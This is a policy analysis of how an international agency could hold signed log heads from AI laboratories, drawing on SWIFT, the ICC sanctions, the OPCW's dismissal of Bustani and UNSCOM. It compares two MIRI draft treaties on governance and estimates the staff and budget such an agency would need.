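The EU's data protection authorities investigated SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006). SWIFT handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, 1.6 billion of them for Europe. It stored every message for 124 days at two centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so that it could recover lost data and banks could settle disputes. A custodian of AI logs would want a second site for the same reasons.

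After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas (orders to produce information) to SWIFT's American centre. SWIFT complied with 64 of them. They covered any transactions that might relate to terrorism, over periods of up to several weeks, including messages sent within the EU. SWIFT copied the data from its mirror into a "black box" owned by the American government, where the Treasury searched it. Newspapers revealed this in June 2006.

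The Belgian privacy authority found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law, and the EU's authorities also judged the arrangement illegal. SWIFT (2006) replied that American law left it no option. It said it had negotiated limits on the searches, including real-time monitoring, and would almost certainly have lost them by going to court. It added that the contractual safeguards its critics recommended would not have stopped the Treasury from reaching data located in the United States. That argument is hard to fault, because SWIFT could choose where to put its second copy, but once the copy was in America, it could do little more than negotiate.

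SWIFT then rebuilt its network and said the change would ease privacy concerns about the subpoenas. SWIFT's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* describes a European zone and a Trans-Atlantic zone, with messages inside Europe staying there. The plan included a new centre in Switzerland by the end of 2009, according to Pinsent Masons' *SWIFT will stop some US processing in 2009*. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a former French anti-terrorism judge, warned that the move might seriously weaken the American tracking programme, Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009) reported. In 2010 the EU and the United States signed an agreement that lets the US Treasury request data stored in Europe, with Europol, the EU's police agency, checking each request.

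According to Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European zone now uses centres in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the Trans-Atlantic zone uses centres in the United States and Switzerland. Messages between the zones are stored in all three countries. The American centre therefore no longer holds payments within Europe, but the Swiss centre serves both zones and holds a copy of everything. The rebuilding moved the complete archive from the reach of the United States to that of Switzerland.

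SWIFT was a private company without immunity, so an agency backed by a treaty would have a stronger case in court. But a full, readable mirror in a second country would still give that country's government a chance to obtain the whole archive, including records about places unconnected to that country.

### The court that lost an email account

The International Criminal Court in The Hague prosecutes individuals for crimes such as genocide. On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on people connected with it, beginning with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, published by the Associated Press in May, Quell (2025) cited court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

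Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. It said it had been in touch with the court since February throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to reporters but would not explain how Khan had lost access, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The court declined to comment.

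Both versions may be true, since Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its contract. Neither side has said publicly who switched the account off. heise online also cites a German magazine's report that Microsoft's lawyers now regard the company as only a platform supplier, which would leave customers to decide which employees may use the platform. That might let the next sanctioned official keep an account, but the customer would be relying on Microsoft's interpretation of its own government's sanctions.

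On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The sanctions freeze the court's property under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to supply it with goods or services without a licence, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The Treasury issued four general licences at the same time, and the broadest expires on 7 April 2027. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) lists their titles, one of which covers telecommunications and enterprise software. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that this licence includes email, web hosting and video conferencing. The court can therefore still buy these services from American companies, but only with the US government's permission.

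The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. It has also reorganised its finances to avoid the dollar and American banks, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*, which draws on Politico.

The inviolability of archives stops a government from seizing files, but it does not oblige a company to keep serving a customer, so it would not have kept Khan's account open. If the United States sanctioned the agency on the same terms, American laboratories might also have to stop depositing log heads, because a deposit could count as a service to a sanctioned body. Lawyers might disagree about that, but a cautious company would probably stop depositing while they argued.

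### What the seat state would learn

If the host country copied every log head in the agency's files, it would know each log's name, its size at every minute, and any gaps. For example, one laboratory's log might normally grow by 300 entries a minute during working hours and 40 at night, then jump one Saturday to 2,000 a minute and stay at that rate for ten days. The host country could infer that a large automated job had run, when it started and how long it lasted. If the laboratory released a new model three months later, the host country could reasonably guess what the job was for.

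This is useful commercial intelligence, but it doesn't reveal how the model works. The host country would learn even less by watching the agency's internet connection. Heads arrive on a fixed schedule and are nearly the same size, so if the laboratory encrypts them in transit, an eavesdropper would learn little more than when one was missed.

A laboratory could hide how fast its log grows by padding it to a constant 2,000 entries a minute. Each filler entry could be the hash of the word "filler" and a long random number, which the laboratory would reveal if an inspector asked about that entry. The log would then have about 1.05 billion entries a year, and the laboratory could afford to store their hashes, which would take up 34 GB. The more serious drawback is that the agency's analysts could no longer notice a log growing faster than the laboratory's declarations would explain. The laboratory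 could record the true daily count in a separate entry for inspectors to read on a visit, but they would learn of any unexplained growth later than the analysts would have.

Mirrored entries would reveal far more if the agency could read them. An activity log might record which engineer approved a job, how many chips it used, what code it ran and which files an agent opened. A seat state could use these details to study a company's research programme or to choose which employee to recruit. It would also find personal information, and SWIFT's critics objected most to the exposure of such information.

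If the agency instead mirrors only hashes, with a random number added to each record before hashing, the host country learns little beyond the number and order of the entries. If the agency stores entries that the laboratory has encrypted, the host country can also see how long each one is. Because the encryption may eventually be broken, this option suits records that lose their value within a few years.

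The agency's own paperwork may be more sensitive than anything the laboratories deposit. Letters about a failed consistency proof, plans for an inspection and analysts' notes show whom the agency suspects. If one of the host country's laboratories is under suspicion, the government could use these records to warn it. Inspectors can limit this risk by reading entries at the laboratory and taking away only the entry numbers, the results of the inclusion proofs and their own conclusions.

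For these reasons, an agency should by default store heads, receipts and perhaps hashes with random numbers added. It should accept encrypted entries only where losing the originals would be serious, and avoid holding readable ones. SWIFT had to decrypt messages in its central systems to check their format, and still does, but a custodian can check a consistency proof without seeing any entries.

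### Four ways to limit the exposure

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A seat in a country with no monitored laboratory | The host using the records to help its own company | The host sharing them with an ally, or another country putting pressure on a supplier |
| Computers that the agency owns and runs | Orders to a cloud company, and a sudden loss of service | Dependence on outside hardware, software updates and banks |
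| Encrypted copies, with the key kept elsewhere | Anyone reading a seized disk | A lost key, or encryption that fails years later |
| A copy in another country under its own immunity agreement | The host destroying or withholding the only copy | A second government that could try to read it |

Running its own computers is the easiest of these for an agency that stores only heads. A year's heads from 100 sites would fit on a memory stick, so the agency would have no technical reason to rent storage. The court's experience suggests that ordinary services such as email and payroll need the same attention, because an agency that could not pay its staff would be able to check few proofs even if it still had every head.

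A neutral host country matters most for protecting the key the agency uses to sign heads and receipts. If the host country also had a monitored laboratory and seized the key, it could work with the laboratory to rewrite the log and produce false heads with valid signatures from both the laboratory and the agency, bearing any date it chose. Anyone who held the original heads could expose the forgery, but a country that had relied on the agency alone could not. The agency can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a device designed not to release it and by splitting control of the device among officials from several countries. The host may not stay neutral, though, because a country without an important AI laboratory today may have one in ten years.

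Encryption works best for the backups. The agency has to read each new head to check it, so at least one working computer must hold the latest heads in readable form. The agency can encrypt older heads and keep the key outside the country where the backup is stored. If SWIFT had been able to run its American mirror this way, the Treasury's subpoenas would have produced unreadable data, and it would have had to seek the key in Europe.

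Estonia is the best-known example of a state keeping its data abroad under immunity. Under a 2017 agreement, it stores copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that it can keep governing if an attack destroys its computers at home. Luxembourg has promised to treat the server space as inviolable, much as it would an embassy. Estonia calls the space a data embassy, although it is not a diplomatic mission.

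An agency could negotiate similar terms with a second country. The IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities allows supplementary agreements with individual states, and the wording of the CTBTO's agreement with Austria could be reused with few changes. The second country should sign before the first backup arrives, because without an agreement only ordinary local law would protect the copy. Estonia and Luxembourg are also allies in the EU and NATO with little reason to quarrel over the servers, whereas an agency whose records might embarrass a great power would be asking more of its second host.

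## Could powerful members control the agency?

A powerful member can reach an agency's records more easily than the host country can, because members vote on the budget, choose the agency's head and often lend it staff. The host can reach them only by breaking a promise or putting pressure on a supplier. In 2002 the United States led a vote that removed the head of the chemical weapons agency. In the 1990s, according to The Washington Post, the United States used technicians it had lent to a UN inspectorate to spy from inside it.

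### What there is to capture

A government that controlled the custodian could influence agency staff's decisions about the heads, but even with complete control it couldn't forge a laboratory's signature or find a different log that matches an old head.

| Decision | What a powerful member could gain | Can software make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which logs to register | Keeping one of its own sites off the list | Partly, if every data center above a set size must register |
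| Whether to accept a new head | Having a rival's valid head refused, so that the rival seems to have a gap | Yes |
| What to do about a late head | Having its own gaps excused as faults | Mostly |
| Whether a laboratory may change its signing key or start a new log | Escaping from an old record | No |
| Whether and when to report a mismatch | Time to prepare an explanation | Yes |
| Whom to tell | Hearing of a rival's mismatch before anyone else | Yes |
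| Whether to ask for entries or a visit | Steering inspectors towards a rival | No |
| Whom to hire | Influence over all the decisions that need a person | No |

The checks on a new head are mechanical, so if the agency relays every head it receives, any member will notice when it rejects a valid one or accepts an invalid one.

Software can also send out the report of a mismatch. If a laboratory's consistency proof fails at 14:00 on a Friday, every member could receive the old head, the new head and the failed proof at 14:01, before anyone has telephoned the Director-General. If a person had to approve the notice, a minister would have the whole weekend to ask that person to delay it.

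Software can mark a head as late and publish the length of the gap, but somebody has to judge whether a power cut explains it. The rules could let that person add an explanation to the record but not delete the gap.

Starting a new log is probably the most dangerous decision on the list. Honest laboratories will sometimes need to do it, as DigiCert did after a single flipped bit ruined its Yeti2022 log. But a new log has no earlier head to check it against, so a friendly custodian could help a laboratory drop an awkward record by accepting a false claim that a disk had failed. Rules can't remove this decision, but they could make it conspicuous by requiring the laboratory to copy the last head of the old log into the first entry of the new one, and the agency to announce the change to all members the same day.

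Hiring matters most in the long run, because staff make every decision that software can't. The test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them, but neither clause sets a penalty.

### Two drafts from the same institute

Members' influence over these decisions depends on who governs the agency. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have published two draft agreements with very different governance arrangements.

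The September 2025 draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's Article III creates an agency much like the existing ones, with a conference of all parties, a council and a technical secretariat. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed a coalition led by the United States and China.

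| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the conference elects | The United States and China at first |
| Say of the other parties | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget | No vote, though the council may invite some of them to its debates |
| Ordinary council decisions | A majority | Both must agree |
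| Control over the technical staff | The council approves their proposals by majority | Either member can veto their decisions |
| Choosing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Both must agree |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | The council members |

If all 15 members of the September council vote, eight can approve an inspection and ten can appoint or recall the Director-General. The five permanent members can't pass anything without elected members, and none of them has a veto. But if one elected member joined them, the six could block an appointment, or stop the council from meeting by staying away, since ten members have to attend.

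Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, since the United States and China lead AI development and no agreement would work without them. A small council can also change the rules faster. Each country would run its own verification alongside the technical body's, so neither would have to depend on the agency for reassurance or give up its existing intelligence work. The council could admit other states, depending on what they bring to the negotiations, although MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

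The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. If China vetoes a higher limit on training runs, the old limit stays and the ban is preserved. But a veto over reports protects the suspect, since the United States can stop a notice about an American laboratory's log if the notice counts as a decision of the technical body. An agreement of this type that included a custodian would have to make such notices automatic, so that there was no decision to veto. Inspections have the same problem, because under the draft's Article III the council approves challenge inspections by consensus, which would apparently let each country block one on its own territory.

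### How the IAEA allots its seats

Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's Board of Governors as the model for their council, but the two have little in common. The board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, with at least one from every region, which in practice fills 13 seats. The conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. No member has a veto, and the board can find a state in breach by a simple majority. It appoints the Director General for four years with the conference's approval.

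The test-ban treaty sets a similar formula for its council, which will form once the treaty is in force. Each of six regions has a fixed number of the 51 seats. At least a third of a region's seats go to states with relevant nuclear capabilities, and regions may also consider how many monitoring stations a state hosts and how much it pays. One seat per region rotates in alphabetical order among the states that have waited longest, so states cannot win it through money or diplomacy.

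An AI agency could reserve some council seats for the countries with the most registered chips and fill the rest by election. The United States and China would then always be on the council but could be outvoted, as Russia and China were when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026.

A government that hosts some of the world's leading AI laboratories has little reason to let a majority of other states accuse them, so it may refuse to join on those terms. The agency needs those laboratories' logs more than any others. Control by the United States and China would also have a safeguard, as long as they remain rivals. An American veto would not stop China from publishing two conflicting log heads if it already had copies of both.

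That safeguard fails if the two governments agree to overlook each other's breaches, or if only the agency holds the log heads. Countries outside the council would also have to accept limits on their AI industries without a vote. None of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish president's statement in September 2026 would initially have a seat on the November council, but they could stand for election to the September council.

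A council of two can also deadlock. Both members must agree on the budget, and the draft's Article III has no provision for years when they don't. Registering logs from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could cause another deadlock. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. If registration depended only on the size of a data center, the council would not need to vote on each Taiwanese site.

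### The vote that removed José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of weapons. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation to a term ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

*Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, records two votes on removing Bustani. In March the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for his resignation, but the motion failed, with 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. OPCW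 (2002) recorded that 113 states had registered for the session, and according to the Sun Journal, 15 of them could not vote because they owed too much in dues.

The voting rules decided the outcome. In the council, a motion of this kind needs two-thirds of all the members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the conference, it needs two-thirds of those voting for or against, so abstentions don't count. The council's vote of 17 to 5 would have been enough under the conference's rule. The conference removed the head of the organisation with 48 votes, a third of its 145 member states, while the council's rule would have required 97. The test-ban treaty has the same two voting rules, and its article on the organisation contains no procedure for dismissing a Director-General, so the CTBTO could face the same dispute.

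In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American ambassador, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of mismanaging the agency's money and refusing to consult its members. He also read out part of a private document, dated 5 April, in which Bustani appeared to offer to replace his Australian deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if Washington dropped the special session. Also on 5 April, Bustani wrote to all the member governments that he could not give special treatment to the largest contributors. The offer is known from the American account, and the United States had every reason to present it unfavourably. If the account is accurate, the threat of dismissal had brought the United States an offer of influence over hiring more than two weeks before the members voted to dismiss him.

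*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports both sides' arguments about Bustani's removal. The OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. The United States blamed Bustani's management, and he blamed a budget that he said the United States had imposed. In its paper, the United States also complained that he had offered his inspectors for UN work in Iraq over members' objections and had threatened punitive inspections in five states that had criticised him. Bustani said that he had been "too independent" and that Washington wanted somebody more obedient. Both explanations could be true, since a government can have real complaints about a manager and also want a more compliant one.

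The tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting members end it at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It said dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, but only after an impartial body had heard the accused. The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

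The judgment cost the OPCW some money but did not reinstate Bustani, who had not asked for his job back. The members had already chosen his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, on 25 July 2002 (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). Both MIRI drafts would let the council recall a Director-General without stating any grounds or holding a hearing. The tribunal's reasoning would count against such a clause, although judges might defer to a treaty that stated the power explicitly.

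### The antennas in the inspectors' cameras

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. It had few staff of its own and relied on people whom governments lent and paid. By the mid-1990s it was watching more than 300 sites with video cameras. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the video to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

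Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had hidden antennas in those stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. His anonymous sources said that the system's main designer was a military intelligence operative and that at least two other technicians lent by the United States worked for the CIA's clandestine service. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, but not the Swedish and Australian diplomats who successively ran the commission. Duelfer was on loan from the State Department, as he explained in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). Most of the intercepted messages had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

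Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's Swedish former head, told Gellman that he could not believe the claim, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and would have found anything odd. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. Gellman's account is detailed and draws on documents as well as interviews, so it deserves more weight than a rumour, but Ekeus disputed a central part of it.

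The reports harmed the inspectors whether or not every detail was right. Iraq had said for years that they were spies. It had barred them after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and the reports gave it an argument for keeping them out. RFE/RL reported that in January 1999 France was already asking for inspectors who were not on loan from governments.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its chairman's plan (United Nations, 2000) put most staff on UN contracts and under the UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's explicit approval. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, member states could give the inspectors intelligence but could not expect any in return. A critic at the Washington Institute thought the new commission was less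 independent because the Security Council could now supervise its chairman more closely. The reform reduced one government's influence over the inspectors but gave the council as a whole more.

A custodian that only receives log heads offers much less cover for spying than UNSCOM did. The laboratory sends each head from its own computer, so no foreign technician has to install anything. The risk returns if the agency installs power meters or a gateway that hashes network traffic, because whoever builds the device could hide a transmitter in it. A laboratory could reasonably insist on taking apart a sample device before accepting any.

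### What Iran accused the IAEA of in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accused the Director General, Rafael Grossi, of giving Israel a pretext with a biased report, and some claimed that the agency had passed confidential information to Israel. Grossi answered that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that the attack was a political decision his report could not justify. The IAEA had itself reported in May that Iran had collected and analysed some of the agency's highly confidential documents.

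Israel could benefit from the IAEA's report on Iran without controlling the agency or even sitting on its board. A government planning an attack can cite any critical finding, however carefully the agency words it. The board had also set the report's timing by asking Grossi in November 2024 for a full account of Iran's past activities, so Iran could present a technical report as part of a Western campaign.

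The danger could be greater for AI. Under Article XII of the November draft, as MIRI summarises it, parties may as a last resort carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. A notice from the custodian could then become part of the legal case for a strike. Unlike the log heads, the agency's register of data centers would help a state aim the strike, because each party has to list the locations of its chip clusters and update the list every 90 days. A state that expected its registration to be used this way would have a strong reason to leave sites off the list.

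### Paying late, or paying for only part of the work

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget in 2002. According to an OPCW official whom Brugger quotes, the United States implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some observers suspected that other governments voted with Washington to save the organisation's finances, though such a secret motive is hard to prove.

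Agencies usually take away a member's vote if it doesn't pay its dues. Under the test-ban treaty, a member loses its vote when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years, unless the cause was beyond its control. A member that pays nothing keeps its vote for about two years, one that withholds half its dues keeps it for about four, and one that withholds a tenth keeps it for about 20. A rich state could therefore use a small, steady shortfall as leverage for decades, while a poor state that can't pay at all would soon lose its vote. At the session that dismissed Bustani, 15 states had lost their votes under such a rule, but the largest contributor still had its vote.

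A government can also choose which work to pay for. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratifying the test-ban treaty, stopped paying for the CTBTO's preparations for on-site inspections but went on funding the monitoring stations. A member of an AI agency could likewise fund the collection of log heads while withholding money for the staff who would read the underlying log entries.

The two MIRI drafts differ in how much one member could hurt the agency by refusing to pay. Under the November draft, if the United States and China split the cost evenly, either could halve the agency's budget by not paying. The September draft spreads the cost over all the parties and lets the council cap any one share. With a cap of 10%, a refusal to pay would remove less than half as large a share of the agency's budget as it would have removed from the OPCW's.

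Storing heads costs so little that the custodian could probably keep doing it after either kind of cut. Inspections cost far more and would be cut back first. UNMOVIC avoided the problem because it was funded by a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. The AI equivalent would be a fee on every registered data center, but the agency would then depend on the companies it was watching, and a large company might threaten to leave.

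### Which safeguards would have made a difference

Automatically releasing every head to every member is the cheapest safeguard and the hardest to undo quietly. The test-ban treaty already requires equal access to all stored data. The rule would not have saved Bustani's job, but there would be less to gain by removing someone like him, because an obedient successor could not withhold a mismatch that every member had already received. It would have made no difference to the antennas used for eavesdropping in Iraq, since the intercepted messages never passed through UNSCOM's files. Iran would probably have complained anyway, because it disputed the IAEA's judgements more than its data.

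A duty to report should have a fixed deadline, so that a Director-General has nothing to decide under pressure. The test-ban treaty requires only that the secretariat inform the council "promptly" of problems it cannot resolve with the state concerned, so that state can gain time by prolonging the talks. A fixed calendar would have helped the IAEA a little in 2025, because Iran could not have blamed the board for requesting a special report at a convenient moment if one had been due on the same date every year.

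A fixed term needs a rule on dismissal, since Bustani had a fixed term and lost his job three years early. The treaty could allow dismissal only for misconduct, after a hearing by an independent panel, and by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The 2002 vote to remove Bustani fell 49 votes short of that threshold. The panel would also have to rule before the members chose a successor. A single, longer term would also remove the head's incentive to please the members who decide on renewal. Hoping for another post creates the same incentive. Grossi entered the race for UN Secretary-General while running the IAEA, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that office. Even if his candidacy has not biased him, a custodian's head should have to wait a few years before seeking such a job.

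Limits on lent staff would have changed the UNSCOM case most. The American technicians answered to Washington and disclosed little to the commission, so they could build what they liked. When the commission's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with their chief engineer, Washington recalled the colonel. Staff on the agency's own payroll would have answered to its head. But an intelligence service can tell an agent to apply for a job, so an AI agency would need checks that don't depend on anyone's loyalty. It could send technicians in pairs from rival countries, publish the design of every device, and let the inspected laboratory watch the installation. Banning loans altogether would make inspectors harder to find, because many of the people who understand AI hardware well enough to inspect it work for American and Chinese companies.

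## Who would staff the agency, and what would it cost?

An agency that can't borrow staff from governments has to recruit them. How hard that would be depends on which of two jobs its members give it. A minimal custodian runs servers, checks the signature and consistency proof on each new head, protects its own signing key, and raises an alarm when a head is late or a proof fails. A verifying custodian also reads log entries, judges whether they are plausible, and sends inspectors to check them against the machines.

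| Task | Which custodian | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the servers running and restoring them after a failure | Both | System administrators |
| Guarding and replacing the signing key | Both | Security engineers, such as those who run certificate authorities |
| Finding out why a proof failed | Both | Programmers who understand Merkle trees and storage faults |
| Registering logs and recording the reasons for gaps | Both | Careful administrators with a lawyer to consult |
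| Judging whether entries are plausible | Verifying | People who have trained large models |
| Comparing the log with chips, power use and stored models | Verifying | Hardware and data center engineers |
| Planning visits and dealing with the host government | Verifying | Experienced inspectors |

None of the minimal custodian's tasks requires any knowledge of AI. Banks, internet companies and certificate authorities already employ people who can do them.

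The closest existing jobs to the verification work are in the IAEA's advertisements. IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations)(P5)*, a 2026 notice, calls for someone who can use knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle and accounting principles to analyse the reports that states send in. A log reader would need to know model training and accounting. A senior inspector's work is closer to management. IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* lists planning inspections, keeping the approach for each site up to date and guiding other staff.

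### A headcount for the minimal job

The headcount below is arithmetic based on stated assumptions, and no agency has tested it.

The agency needs someone on duty at all hours, because a proof can fail at any time and the agency should call the laboratory within the hour. OPCW staff get 30 days of annual leave, according to the OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. If an employee also takes ten public holidays and spends six days on training or off sick, 214 of the year's 260 working days remain, or about 33 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 5.1 people, or five people and a little overtime.

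One person on duty is enough if the links are reliable. Suppose 100 sites send heads and their links are down 3.4% of the time, as the CTBTO's were in 2025. That makes about 29,800 hours of outage a year across all the sites. If a typical outage lasts six hours, the duty officer would have to deal with about 14 a day. If the links worked 99.9% of the time, there would be about three a week.

| Role | People | Assumption |
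|---|---|---|
| Duty officers | 5 | One post, day and night |
| System engineers | 4 | Each is on call one week in four |
| Security and key staff | 3 | Two must act together to use the key, and the third covers absences |
| Registry staff | 4 | They register logs, handle changes of signing key and follow up gaps |
| Management, legal and administrative staff | 8 | The CTBTO's ratio of 107 such staff to 218 in verification work |
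| Total | 24 | |

The IAEA's staff costs give a rough estimate for the custodian. The IAEA puts its 2024 spending on salaries and benefits at about €396 million. The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* gives the agency's size as 2,500 staff, so each costs around €160,000 a year, including benefits. At that rate, twenty-four people would cost €3.8 million a year. Staff account for 74% of the operating budget in the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and at the same share the custodian's whole budget would be about €5.2 million a year.

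This estimate is close to the €5.1 million that the IAEA has budgeted for incident and emergency work in 2026. That programme includes a centre in Vienna that, according to the IAEA, was operating around the clock in June 2026. The programme also helps governments prepare for emergencies, so the match is partly coincidental, but it suggests the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

The total depends heavily on the number of people on duty. With two officers on duty at all times, the agency would need about 31 staff and €6.7 million. With no duty officers and software that pages an engineer at home, it would need about 16 staff and €3.5 million. It could also do without most of the eight administrative posts by working inside an existing organisation. These figures exclude the cost of writing and testing the software before the agency opens.

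### What the existing agencies spend

The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of $139.3 million for the year. Its data centre in Vienna, with 103 staff, is the closest comparison for a minimal custodian, but its analysts also review seismic events, which a custodian of log heads would not need to do. Another 78 people look after the monitoring stations, 33 prepare for on-site inspections and four monitor quality.

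The IAEA's safeguards department resembles a verifying custodian. It has around 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors, according to IAEA's *Safeguards*, which is a few years old. The regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171.4 million. Another €51.3 million of verification work and equipment, nearly a quarter of what the department says it needs, depends on members volunteering extra money.

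The OPCW also does verification, on a smaller scale. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of international civil servants enforcing the chemical weapons treaty at about 100. The encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* gives the OPCW's 2020 budget as €71.0 million, and today's budget is probably higher.

| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | Closest job |
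|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | 325, of whom 103 work in the data centre | $139.3 million (2025 and 2026) | Minimal, plus the running of a sensor network |
| IAEA safeguards | About 870, including 275 inspectors | €171.4 million (2026), plus voluntary money | Verifying |
| OPCW | About 100 enforcing the treaty | €71.0 million (2020) | Verifying |

The IAEA's safeguards department has two staff for every three of the 1,300 facilities and locations it visits. At that ratio, a custodian that also does verification would need roughly 67 staff for 100 AI sites. That is probably too few, since a large data center runs new jobs every day, while much of the world's nuclear material sits in storage.

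A second estimate starts from the visits. It assumes that four inspectors visit each of the 100 sites every three months, which is how often the IAEA had to service its equipment in Iran, and that each visit takes an inspector ten working days, including travel, preparation and the report. The visits would then take 16,000 working days a year, or the time of 75 inspectors. With as many analysts, technicians and other staff per inspector as the IAEA has, the department would have about 240 people. At the IAEA's spending per head, they would cost between €47 million and €62 million a year, depending on whether voluntary contributions are counted. The secure facility for repeating a laboratory's computations would cost extra.

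A minimal custodian would therefore cost about a tenth as much as a verifying one, and less than 4% of the CTBTO's budget. Even so, it would need new money. Members kept the 2026 budgets of both the CTBTO and the IAEA at their 2025 levels, although the IAEA had proposed a 3.8% increase to keep up with prices. Members also pay late. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected only about 84% of that year's dues, compared with about 95% of the 2024 dues by the end of 2024.

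### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think talent would be harder to find for AI inspections than for earlier treaties. They say IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million, but they cite no source for either range. By these figures, the engineers earn about four to 37 times as much.

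The inspectors' range looks plausible. It is below the IAEA's average cost of around €160,000 per head, which includes benefits as well as salaries. It also fits the inspectors' grade. OPCW's *Inspector* (2017), a vacancy notice for chemists and production experts, places the job at P-3. The OPCW uses the UN system's scales, which set pay by grade and length of service, and the ordinary professional grades run from P-1 to P-5.

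The pay gap is smaller after tax, because OPCW salaries are normally exempt from national income tax. An engineer who pays 35% in tax would have to earn $200,000 to match an inspector who takes home $130,000. The engineer at the bottom of the range still earns two and a half times that $200,000.

The pay gap would hardly affect a minimal custodian, which needs no machine-learning engineers, although good security engineers are also expensive. A verifying custodian would need perhaps only 20 machine-learning engineers among its 240 staff, to judge the difficult entries and train the others. Paying those 20 people $500,000 each instead of $130,000 would add $7.4 million a year, a large but manageable increase. At $3 million each, they would cost $60 million, about as much as the rest of the agency.

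The total cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the pay scale, at least at the lower end of the range. An agency that follows UN grades has to pay a machine-learning engineer the same as a chemist at the same grade. The treaty could allow a special scale for a few posts, but governments might object to paying an inspector more than their own ministers, and other staff would have reason to resent the difference.

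Not everyone chooses a job for the pay. The IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 professional posts were empty, up from 144 two years earlier, but the agency attributes the increase to budget constraints that delayed recruitment. The CTBTO's vacancy rate is below 5%. These numbers are weak evidence about AI specialists, because nuclear inspectors have few private employers to choose from. Even so, the IAEA runs targeted campaigns for specialists who are hard to recruit. Its safeguards department also wants outside help to improve its staff's knowledge of AI, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

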